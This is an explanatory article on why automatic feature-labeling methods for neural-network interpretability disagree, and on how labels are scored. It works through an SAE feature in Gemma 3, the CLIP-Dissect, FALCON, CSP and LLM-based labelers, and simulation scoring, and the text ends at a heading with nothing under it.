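# Disagreement Among Automatic Feature-Labeling Methods as a Diagnostic Signal

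## What does it mean for two labelers to disagree about a feature?

Automatic feature labeling is the use of software, usually a large language model, to give short, ordinary-language names to the internal components of a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, whose goal Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as reverse-engineering the algorithms inside a trained network. A person can name a hundred components by hand, but a modern model yields hundreds of thousands, so researchers use automatic methods. The several methods now available often name the same component differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *DECODE* that the language models behind these methods differ in their assumptions and linguistic habits and often produce contradictory descriptions. It is harder to establish whether those differences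 explain any particular disagreement, as a case from May 2026 illustrates.

### Feature 62551

A feature is a single number that a network computes for each input. Its activation is the value that this number takes on a particular input or token (a word or a piece of one). The output of one neuron is a feature in this sense. Many recent studies work instead with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite a larger model's internal state as a sum of a few active features from a large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. Each SAE takes the model's internal state at one layer, a vector x, and computes

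f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each entry of f(x) is one feature. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from the few entries that are not zero. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalizes the number of active features. Names play no part in this procedure, so someone has to work out afterwards what a feature stands for, if it stands for anything.

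The LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* compared names for features from one of these SAEs, which has about 262,000 features and belongs to layer 41 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A feature's label is the words given to it, and a labeler is a method that produces labels. Most labelers start from activating examples, which are texts on which the feature's activation is above zero or a set threshold. The two main labelers in the post both start from the five passages with the highest activations. One, eleuther_acts_top5, shows the passages to a language model and asks what they have in common. The other, baez, which the post introduces, cuts each passage off at its most strongly activating token, converts Gemma's internal state at that token into an English description, and asks a language model to summarize the five descriptions.

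For feature 62551, baez produced the label "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". eleuther_acts_top5 produced a narrower and odder label, for pieces of the word "Redbubble" or function words such as prepositions and articles, in how-to text about Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace.

The activating examples partly explain the difference. The three strongest are about making money on Redbubble, and the fourth resembles the FAQ page of an online shop that sells honey. The seventh is a release note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit. The Redbubble label fits three of the four strongest examples and the e-commerce label fits all four, but neither fits the seventh or eighth.

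### The experiment behind the two labels

Feature 62551 was one of 40 that the post drew at random from those with at least 15 activating examples. Three labelers named each feature: baez, eleuther_acts_top5, and baez_last, a variant of baez that keeps only the final paragraph of each English description. Each of the 120 labels came from its feature's five strongest examples.

The post then tested the labels on examples 6 to 15. This requires a scorer, a model or person that tests how well a label predicts the feature's behavior. In two of the three tests, a language model received a label and 20 shuffled examples, some from the feature and some from other features, and judged which ones matched. Average scores were close to chance for all three labelers. The third test used embeddings, vectors that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. On average, the labels were closer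 to the activating examples than to the others by only 0.01 to 0.02 in cosine similarity, and about 40% of the labels were closer to the others. These results are poor because the tests should have been fairly easy. The non-matching examples came from other features at random, so a roughly correct label should have been enough to reject most of them.

The post attributes the eleuther_acts_top5 scores to labels that are built from the strongest examples and do not describe the weaker ones. It takes this argument from *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Robert_AIZI, 2024), which responds to a report in which Anthropic named one SAE feature after the Golden Gate Bridge. That feature does correspond to the bridge at very high activations. But Robert_AIZI estimates from a published graph that these make up less than a tenth of all its activations, and that a typical text that activates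 the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. An operator who shut down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature activated would therefore face many false alarms, because that feature also activates weakly on much else. In the discussion under the response, another researcher agreed that strong examples should not define a feature, but argued that strength still matters because removing weak activations does less damage to the model's predictions, which would make a label for the strongest activations incomplete but not arbitrary.

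The post's explanation for baez is different and more speculative. The English descriptions come from about two thirds of the way through the model, where the internal state may correspond less closely to the words of the input. A test that compares labels with input text could then miss what the label captures.

Feature 62551 fits the first explanation well because its release note and its bandit both fall within the range the post kept for testing. But the experiment cannot confirm either explanation. It includes no labels built from weaker examples, which would show whether a wider sample helps, and no labels written by people. Scores would also be near chance if the tests were insensitive, or if many of the 40 features had no pattern that anyone could name. The post leaves open whether the labelers or the tests are at fault.

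### Labels that differ without conflicting

The two labels for feature 62551 also may not conflict. Some pairs of labels differ only in wording, such as "programming errors" and "bugs in code". Others differ in breadth, as this pair mostly does, since a guide to selling on Redbubble is a selling guide. The labels lead to different predictions only for texts about online selling but not Redbubble, such as the honey shop's FAQ. This feature was chosen for the post because the embeddings of its two labels were among the furthest apart in the sample. Embeddings can evidently be far apart even when one label covers almost everything the other does.

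A difference in breadth can still matter a great deal. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a labeler of the same name, describes a feature labeled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features with their examples and labels. The new labeler gave the label as the programming language Dart. Texts written to match the broad label did not activate the feature, while texts written to match the narrow one activated it strongly. In a second case, the older label was "third-person singular verbs" and the new one was the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the older label was true of the texts that activate the feature, but it also covered other verbs that do not activate it. *SAEExplainer* presents both cases to show the strengths of its own method, so they are little evidence of how often such differences occur.

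These differences are hard to judge because not every feature has a correct label to compare against. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to label SAE features, using Neuronpedia's labels as the answer key. On features held out from training, the best model's labels predicted activations slightly better than Neuronpedia's did, with an average correlation of about 0.46 against 0.43. A label that differs from the reference may therefore be the better of the two. Disagreement is attractive as evidence because researchers can observe it without knowing the right answer.

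### Four candidate causes

When two labels conflict, or differ enough in breadth to matter, the main possible causes are a feature with several meanings, labeler bias, a poorly defined feature, and noise. Each of these can be made to explain the labels for feature 62551.

Two labelers may disagree because the feature is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, and each label names a real part of its behavior. The term arose from work on neurons, and the usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where "features" are the properties that the network keeps track of. Those properties then have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, however, that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves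 show that superposition is the cause. SAEs are meant to separate shared meanings, but their training encourages one concept per feature without guaranteeing it. Feature 62551 may respond to selling guides and, separately, to release notes, but both of its labels describe the commercial examples. The evidence for other meanings is in the weaker examples, which neither label mentions, so a person who looked only at the disagreement would not have found it.

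The difference may instead come from labeler bias, a method's tendency to produce a certain kind of label whatever the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists faults that earlier studies found in labels built from strong examples, including being too broad and failing to capture the feature's effect on the model's output. According to the LessWrong post, baez leaned toward syntactic descriptions such as "opening delimiters" across the 40 features, while eleuther_acts_top5 leaned toward concrete items such as "currency symbols". Feature 62551 is a partial exception, because baez gave the topic and the other labeler included the function words. Baez may also have another bias because it uses a natural language autoencoder to turn internal states into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026),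 which presented this type of system, found that its descriptions typically match a text's theme but can get specifics wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might mention a king who does not appear in it. A labeler that depends on such descriptions could plausibly keep "online selling" and lose "Redbubble", though the post did not test this.

A third possibility is that the feature is poorly defined, meaning it has no stable pattern, or none that a short phrase about inputs can capture. Kim and colleagues call the first kind "noisy activation" and look for it where labels agree little and a person also sees no pattern in the examples. A list that runs from Redbubble through honey to a bandit suggests noisy activation. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need a separate category, and a list of eight passages could look much the same in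 either case. The second kind is easier to overlook. The LessWrong post reproduces an example from Anthropic's research, a feature labeled "say a capital", for which the token after the peak activation is always a capital city. The pattern is regular, but it concerns what comes next, so a labeler that attends only to the peak token and the words before it may report something vague or wrong.

Finally, the difference may be noise, meaning that the same labelers would have produced different labels on another run. The post reports one label per labeler for each feature, so it doesn't show how much each labeler varies between runs. The available examples also depend partly on the text collection. Neuronpedia's page for feature 62325 in the same SAE lists a collection of 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, in which that feature has no known activations. A different collection might have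 put other passages in the top five for feature 62551. Noise in labels is distinct from noise in scores, since van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that a feature's score can change substantially with the random selection of examples even while the labels remain close in meaning. They also note that a change of text collection may expose a real property of the feature, such as specialization in one kind of text or polysemanticity, so not every shift between collections is noise.

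These causes can operate together. A biased labeler has more to choose from when a feature has two meanings, and the chance selection of examples affects the label more when a feature has no clear pattern. The evidence for feature 62551 is two labels, each from a single run, and descriptions of a handful of passages. The feature was chosen for the post because its labels were far apart. This evidence shows that a large difference can occur, but not which cause produced it or how common such differences are among the SAE's other features.

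## How do embedding-based, contrastive and language-model labelers arrive at a name?

A labeler can only return a name that its inputs support and its vocabulary contains, so some disagreements come from how the two methods work and would appear for almost any feature. The two main labelers of feature 62551 started from the same five passages, so any difference due to design came from how they processed those passages. Other pairs of labelers start from different inputs.

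Three families of labelers are in common use. Embedding-based labelers compare embeddings of activating examples with embeddings of candidate words. Contrastive labelers use activating examples along with contrastive examples, which resemble them but activate the feature weakly or not at all. Language-model labelers give a language model evidence about the feature and ask for a description. The families overlap because the other two can also use contrastive examples. Researchers built the embedding-based and contrastive methods below for image models and most of the language-model methods for text models, so the results mostly compare methods within a family.

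### Matching activations to a word list

Network Dissection, an early method for image models, relied on images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each concept, so it could name only those concepts. Later methods avoid this marking by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into embeddings in a shared space. Training on captioned images moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. These methods can then compute the similarity between any image and any word with a simple calculation on their embeddings.

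Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built a labeler on this property. It takes a network, a set of N images without annotations, and a list of M candidate concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. The method has three steps:

1. It computes a matrix P with N rows and M columns. Each entry is the dot product of one image's embedding and one concept's embedding, so a column shows how well a single concept fits every image.
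2. It runs the images through the network and records the feature's activation on each, averaged over positions in the image. This gives a list q of N numbers.
3. It compares q with every column of P and returns the concept whose column matches best.

The definition of a match in the last step has a large effect on the labels. Cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that do not activate the feature strongly. The measure that worked best builds on the formula

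log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is a candidate concept, B is the set of images with the highest activations, and λ is a constant. The first term is high when the concept fits those images. The second term favors concepts that fit few images in general, which counts against words that would suit almost any photograph. The final version, SoftWPMI, replaces the sharp boundary of B with a probability that each image belongs to it. The constant λ therefore influences how specific the labels are, and whoever runs the method has to choose it.

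The effect of the word list is easier to measure. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the output features of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for which the correct label is the name of the class. They scored each label by the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and that of the class name. The average rose from 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000 words, and to 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. The 0.53 was for images from ImageNet, the collection the classifier was trained on, and it fell to 0.37 with the same list and images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The features and the algorithm were the same in every run. Features inside a network have no class name to compare against, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is for them, but the method cannot give them a word missing from its list either.

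The labels use only a small part of the list. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to several image models with the standard 20,000 words. After they removed unreliable labels, only 1,450 different words remained across all the models, and "green" labeled 19 features in the first layer of one model. Two labelers that draw on the same list may therefore agree partly because few of its words are ever chosen.

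CLIP-Dissect always returns a best match, even for a feature with no clear pattern, so users need a separate step to discard unreliable labels. Oikarinen and Weng suggested a fixed similarity cutoff of 0.16. Dorszewski and colleagues pointed out that the similarity depends on the images and the word list, and used the average similarity in each layer as the cutoff instead. About 320 of the 768 features in a typical layer of the transformer models kept their labels. Whether a feature has a label can therefore depend on the choice of cutoff.

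SemanticLens, the labeler that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced, works from the strongest examples alone. It retrieves the images with the highest activations and crops each one to the region that contributed to the activation. CLIP or a similar model embeds the crops, and the method averages the embeddings into a single vector that stands for the feature. In experiments on ImageNet, the average settled down by about 30 images. The label is the candidate t with the highest value of

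cos(ϑ, t) − cos(ϑ, t₀)

where ϑ is the averaged vector and t₀ is the embedding of an empty text. In this formula the second term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one comes first. It affects whether the best candidate clears the threshold for being a label at all.

Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that differ from image to image, but it keeps anything that most of the images share. It also produces a single vector even when the images show two unrelated things, and that vector may lie closest to a word that describes neither. Dreyer and colleagues report that polysemantic features can match every candidate weakly.

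A missing label in SemanticLens may also result from a gap in the word list. Dreyer and colleagues examined the features that a classifier uses to recognize oxen, and three of them matched no candidate label better than the empty text. The researchers looked at the images and found that these features responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear in the training pictures of oxen. The user's list had not included these ordinary concepts. A different labeler could have named the features, and the two methods would then have disagreed because of the list.

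CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens can choose different names even when they use the same list of candidate names, because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images and SemanticLens compares crops. If a feature responds to wheels, the whole images may mostly show cars on roads, while the crops will mostly show wheels.

### Removing what weakly activating images share

Cropping cannot remove irrelevant content that sits in the same region as the relevant content. Contrastive labelers address this by finding images that have the irrelevant content but do not activate the feature.

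*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, an early labeler of this kind. FALCON takes all images on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold and crops them to the activating region. For each crop, it uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. It extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions and drops general words such as "photo". It then scores each remaining word or phrase by taking, for every image, the similarity of the closest retrieved caption that contains it, or zero if none does, and averaging over the images.

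The contrastive step needs images that resemble the strongly activating ones except in what the feature responds to. FALCON defines similarity by the network's own features. It selects images on which the target feature's activation is below average but the other features' activations are similar to those on the strongly activating images. It then extracts words from these images in the same way and deletes them from the label.

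One published example is a feature that responds to the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. "White" scored highest at 0.37, followed by "dog" at 0.30. The more specific words "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" scored from 0.29 down to 0.16. The weakly activating images also showed white things and dogs, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words. A labeler that reported only the highest-scoring word would have chosen "white", which fits the images but also fits many that leave the feature inactive. The disagreement between "white" and "shaggy" would come entirely from the deletion step.

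Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowd workers which of three sets of concepts best described the strongly activating images but not the weakly activating ones. Across 115 features, the workers chose FALCON's concepts 86% of the time, those of MILAN, a model trained on human captions, 13% of the time, and those of Network Dissection almost never. The question favors FALCON, the only one of the three methods that uses such a contrast. FALCON's coverage is also limited, because it requires more than ten images above the activation threshold and only about 20% of the features in the models met that condition.

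Deletion is also all-or-nothing. If "dog" is partly relevant to the Komondor feature, FALCON cannot keep it with a lower weight. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* and propose a method that reduces the influence of shared content by degrees.

### The carton and the cat

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) extends SemanticLens. For each of the feature's top images, it finds the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, on which the activation is below the feature's average. It then adjusts the embedding of the top image:

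v = p − g (p · n) n

Here p is the embedding of the activating image, n is the embedding of its contrastive partner, and both have length 1. The dot product p · n measures how much of p points in the direction of n. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to subtract. CSP adds up the adjusted vectors, weighting images with higher activations more, and picks the candidate word whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

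Bouanani and colleagues motivate the method with a feature that responds to cartons in a collection where cats often sit in cartons. A version with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let "carton" be the vector (1, 0) and "cat" the vector (0, 1). The activating image shows a cat in a carton, with the cat more prominent, so p = (0.6, 0.8). The contrastive image shows a cat alone, so n = (0, 1). Then p · n = 0.8, and

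v = (0.6, 0.8 − 0.8g)

| Strength g | v | Score of "carton" | Score of "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

The label changes at g = 0.25, where both words score 0.6. Two researchers who chose values of g on either side of 0.25 would report different names for the same feature, even if they used the same images and word list.

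The result also depends on which other names are on the list. Suppose it includes "cat in carton", with an embedding halfway between those of the two words, at about (0.71, 0.71). This phrase scores 0.99 at g = 0 and 0.71 at g = 0.5, higher than either single word in both cases. "Carton" overtakes it only above about g = 0.69. The calculation cannot show which name is right, because a feature that responds to cartons and one that responds only to cats in cartons could have the same top image and the same contrastive partner. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that CSP may suppress part of the true concept in such a case.

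In real embeddings, the vectors for two concepts are rarely at right angles, so subtracting the cat direction also removes a little of the carton. The loss is worst when the contrastive image is very similar to the activating one. In one failure, the contrastive images for an elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed so much of the animal meaning that the method returned "elephant tree", a kind of plant. At g = 0.5 it returned "African elephant".

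Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on 200 features from each of four models, two of them classifiers and two of them SAEs trained on CLIP's internal states. In their main test, an image generator makes pictures from a label, and the label's score is the feature's average activation on those pictures as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. With a standard list of class names and full subtraction, CSP averaged 34.4% on ResNet-50, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens. On one of the SAEs, the averages were 57.2%, 53.2% and 50.4%, in the same order. On the other two models, CSP led CLIP-Dissect by only about one percentage point. Raising g from 0 to 1 improved the ResNet-50 result at every step, while the SAE result peaked at 0.9.

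Part of CSP's advantage may come from weighting images by activation rather than from the contrast. With 100 top images per feature instead of 30, SemanticLens, which counts every image equally, lost 14% of its score on ResNet-50, while CSP lost 4%. But two simpler contrastive methods, which just subtract the contrastive scores or embeddings, did clearly worse than CSP, so the form of the calculation seems to matter.

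The ranking changes under other tests. A method called Linear Explanations came first, with 27.6%, on a test of the correlation between a feature's real activations and those predicted from the label. CSP scored 24.2%. Linear Explanations fits its labels to a feature's whole activation range, which this test also measures. CSP works from the images that activate a feature most strongly, and the image-generator test gives higher scores to labels that produce strong activations.

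In a medical case study, CSP at full strength did worse than SemanticLens, the method it was meant to improve. With eight diagnoses as the word list, the correlation was 12.2% for CSP and 18.3% for SemanticLens. The features came from a model for photographs of skin lesions, which all look much alike, and the average similarity between activating and contrastive images was 0.96. Full subtraction between embeddings that similar leaves a vector only 0.28 times the original length, which may retain little of the relevant content. With added candidate labels from a language model that had seen both sets of images, CSP at g = 0.5 reached 25.3%, the best result of any method.

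### Contrastive examples in a prompt

Those additional candidates came from a second use of contrastive examples, which involves no projection. Bouanani and colleagues gave a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) a grid of nine activating images and asked for three concepts shared by all of them. In the contrastive version, they also gave the model a grid of nine contrastive images and asked for concepts present in the first grid and absent from the second.

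Each version produced 600 labels for 200 SAE features. On average, 529 were distinct with the contrastive grid, against 390 without it. The grid also increased the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. When the prompt showed only activating images, the model evidently repeated general phrases more often. For example, one feature's activating images showed women in varied settings, and the labels concerned human activities in general. When the prompt also included contrastive images, which showed mostly men, the labels concerned women.

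More varied labels are not necessarily more accurate, since a model that answered at random would also produce many different labels. Longer phrases also repeat less often than short ones, whatever they describe, and some of the added variety may be different wordings of the same idea. Other measurements are better evidence of accuracy, although no people judged the labels. The correlation between labels and activations improved significantly for all but one of the vision-language models, with the largest gain above 18%. The labels' similarity to the activating images rose by only 1.0%, and their similarity to the contrastive images fell by only 0.6%.

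Adding contrastive images changes the words that the same model uses for the same features, so a contrastive labeler and an ordinary one will often differ even when a feature has a single clear meaning. Labels can also look more different than they are. For one ResNet-50 feature, CSP returned "thatch palm", SemanticLens "resort area" and Linear Explanations "palm", but these labels are related because thatch palms are palms and often grow at resorts.

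### Asking a language model to describe examples

Language-model labelers generate names without a word list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for labeling SAE features in text models.

The first step is to collect activations, so a labeler of this type has no examples to base a name on if a feature never activates in the sampled text. One study ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in pieces of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was active. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% never activated, and another 15% activated no more than 200 times. With longer pieces of text, only 5% never activated.

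For every remaining feature, the pipeline selects 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. It marks the activating tokens with special brackets and lists the strength of each activation after the text. Because the examples are so short, a feature that depends on something more than 32 tokens back is likely to get a poor label.

The examples then go to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They prompted it for a short description of the patterns the examples share, with instructions to ignore uninformative examples and not to list several possible interpretations. These instructions keep labels readable but also influence their content. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the label has to name one, join both in a phrase, or use wording general enough to cover both. Two explainers could therefore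 produce different labels from the same examples.

### How the choice of examples changes the label

Most features activate at many different strengths, so researchers have to choose which strengths the 40 examples should represent. Paulo and colleagues compared using only the strongest examples, a random selection from all activating examples, and an equal number from each tenth of the activation range.

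Labels based on the strongest examples tend to be narrow. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". Apparently the feature responds to a string of letters as well as to a concept, and the strongest examples contained only the concept. In a detection test, a language model used each label to judge which texts activate the feature. It was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the wider one.

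Sampling more widely can also make the pattern harder to find. For a second feature, the label based on the strongest examples was about food, leftovers and eating, and it was right in 89% of the judgments. The label based on random examples was about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which would fit a great deal of English text. It was right only 54% of the time, close to chance. The weaker examples seem to have made the food pattern harder to distinguish from ordinary grammar.

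Paulo and colleagues picked these two features as illustrations. Across a test set of more than 500 features, the differences were small. The median detection score was 0.72 for the strongest examples and 0.74 for each of the other options, while the strongest examples did slightly better on a test that compares embeddings. Although the overall scores were similar, labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting texts that do not activate the feature and worse at recognizing texts that activate it weakly.

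Two copies of the same labeler can give "buffer" and "buffer or Buffy" for one feature, or "food" and "words near prepositions" for another, purely because they sample examples differently. A wider sample improved the label for one of these features and made it worse for the other, which suggests that widening the sample is not a reliable remedy. The Redbubble label for feature 62551 came from only the strongest examples, which would tend to produce a narrow label.

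### Naming a feature by its effect on the output

All the labelers discussed so far describe the inputs that activate a feature. An active feature also affects the model's output, and that effect may be easier to name. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words connected with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. The feature labeled "say a capital" is similar.

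Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of labeling features from their effects. VocabProj needs no text at all. It uses the direction v that the feature adds to the model's internal state, and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns the final internal state into one score per token. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. VocabProj gives the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model, which writes a label. The calculation ignores whatever the layers between the feature and the output do, and in tests it worked less well for features in early layers.

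TokenChange measures the effect directly. It runs 32 random prompts through the model, then runs them again with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score and gives the language model the 20 tokens with the largest increases and the 20 with the largest decreases. Paulo and colleagues used a similar method, but their prompts were texts that activate the feature, cut off at the first activating token. These prompts show what the feature does where it normally occurs rather than in arbitrary text, so the two methods could produce different labels for a feature whose effect depends on context.

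Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from activating examples with labels from VocabProj for 100 SAE features. They included only labels that had passed a test on inputs and a test on outputs, and sorted the pairs by hand:

- In 41% of cases the two labels were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that fit together. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to concern phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".
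- In another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. For one feature, the input label concerned notable places, organizations and events, and the output label concerned self-reflection and purpose.

Comparing the wording would have shown a difference in 59 of the 100 features, but both labels could be right in 46 of those. This is direct evidence that labelers can disagree because they describe different aspects of a feature. The figures are rough because the sample is small and the tests were lenient. A label passed the input test if texts written to match it activated the feature more, on average, than neutral texts. It passed the output test if a language model matched it to the right one of three sets of text, which happens a third of the time by chance. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect poor labels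 rather than separate aspects of a feature.

Labels based on examples generally did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually improved results on both tests, which again suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also provide a label when no text is known to activate the feature, which was true of up to 29% of features in some SAEs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output labels and tokens of such features. The prompts activated 62% of those in the model's main internal state but only 9% of those in another type of layer. Output-based labelers have trouble, however, with anything that tokens do not express well, such as a feature that tracks position in a text. The study also did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes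 from those it suppresses, so a feature labeled "war" could in principle make the model avoid the subject.

The table lists the differences that can arise from these designs alone, even for a feature with one clear meaning.

| Family | Evidence used | Possible vocabulary | Differences that follow from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-based (CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens) | Activations on whole images, or crops of the strongest images | A list chosen in advance | Different lists give different names. A concept missing from the list cannot appear. Whole images can favor the scene, and crops the part. |
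| Contrastive (FALCON, CSP) | Strongly activating images and similar images with weak activations | Words from a caption collection (FALCON) or a chosen list, sometimes with generated phrases (CSP) | Labels omit or play down what both sets of images share. The choice of contrastive images and of g can change the name. |
| Language model, from examples | Short texts with the activating tokens marked, or grids of images | Any short phrase | The strongest examples favor narrow labels. Examples from the whole range favor broad and sometimes vague ones. |
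| Language model, from effects | Tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses | Any short phrase, but only for concepts that tokens can express | The label describes what the model is likely to write next, which may differ from what activates the feature. |

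## How does simulation-based scoring test a label?

Two labelers can disagree just because they are designed differently, so researchers need to test each label against the feature itself. Most features have no established label to compare against, but a good label should let someone who has not seen the feature's activations predict them. Simulation scoring measures how accurate these predictions are. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at OpenAI, and most later tests either simplify it or are designed to detect what it misses.

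### Predicting activations from the label alone

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the original procedure, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the five 64-token excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It reads the label and some new excerpts, without their activations, and predicts a value for every token.
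3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The prediction is usually a weighted average rather than a number that the simulator writes out. The simulator assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and these probabilities are the weights (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If 8 and 10 each have a probability of one half, the prediction is 9.

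The correlation is Pearson's:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over every token in the new excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so it measures the pattern of activation but not its absolute strength.

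A label can earn this score in two ways, by identifying the right excerpts or by identifying the right tokens within an excerpt. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In the first term, r_w is the correlation within excerpts, calculated after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' values. In the second term, r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted excerpt averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A label such as "texts about football" could earn a positive score through the second term even if it didn't indicate which words activate the feature.

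OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret because the label may be wrong, the neuron may do something too complicated to describe in a short phrase, or the simulator may apply a good label badly.

### Two wrong labels with similar scores

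A blog post from the research group EleutherAI describes two ways a label can fail, using the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall (it covers most of the feature's activations) but low precision (many of its predictions are wrong). The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

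The six-token example below shows how simulation scoring treats these errors. The feature's activations are invented, and each column of predictions shows what a simulator would output if it applied the label perfectly.

| Token | Real activation | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" | "Stop after a negative contraction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
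| another word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| another word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| another word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Simulation score** | | **0.70** | **0.73** | **0.99** |

The real activations average 3, so their differences from the average are (7, −3, −3, 5, −3, −3). The predictions from "the word stop" average 5, with differences of (5, 5, −5, 5, −5, −5). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 90. The squares add up to 110 for the first list and 150 for the second, so the score is 90 / √(110 × 150), or about 0.70. The same steps give 70 / √(110 × 83.3), about 0.73, for "stop after don't" and 120 / √(110 × 133.3), about 0.99, for "stop after a negative contraction". The last score is below 1 only because the label predicts equal activations where the real ones are 10 and 8.

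The first two labels contradict each other about "bus stop" and "won't stop", yet their scores are almost the same. The feature has only one meaning, and each label gets it wrong in a different way. Similar, fairly high scores for two conflicting labels therefore don't show that a feature has two meanings. The comparison also depends on the test texts. Without the "bus stop" token, the broad label would score 0.99 too.

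In other cases the scores separate competing labels. Choi and colleagues show five labels that one language model wrote for a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The label for word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A label about the capital letters "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The other two, which referred vaguely to technical terms, scored 0.04 and 0.01. Disagreement like this mostly reflects bad guesses, and the scores are enough to discard them.

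### Tests with yes-or-no answers

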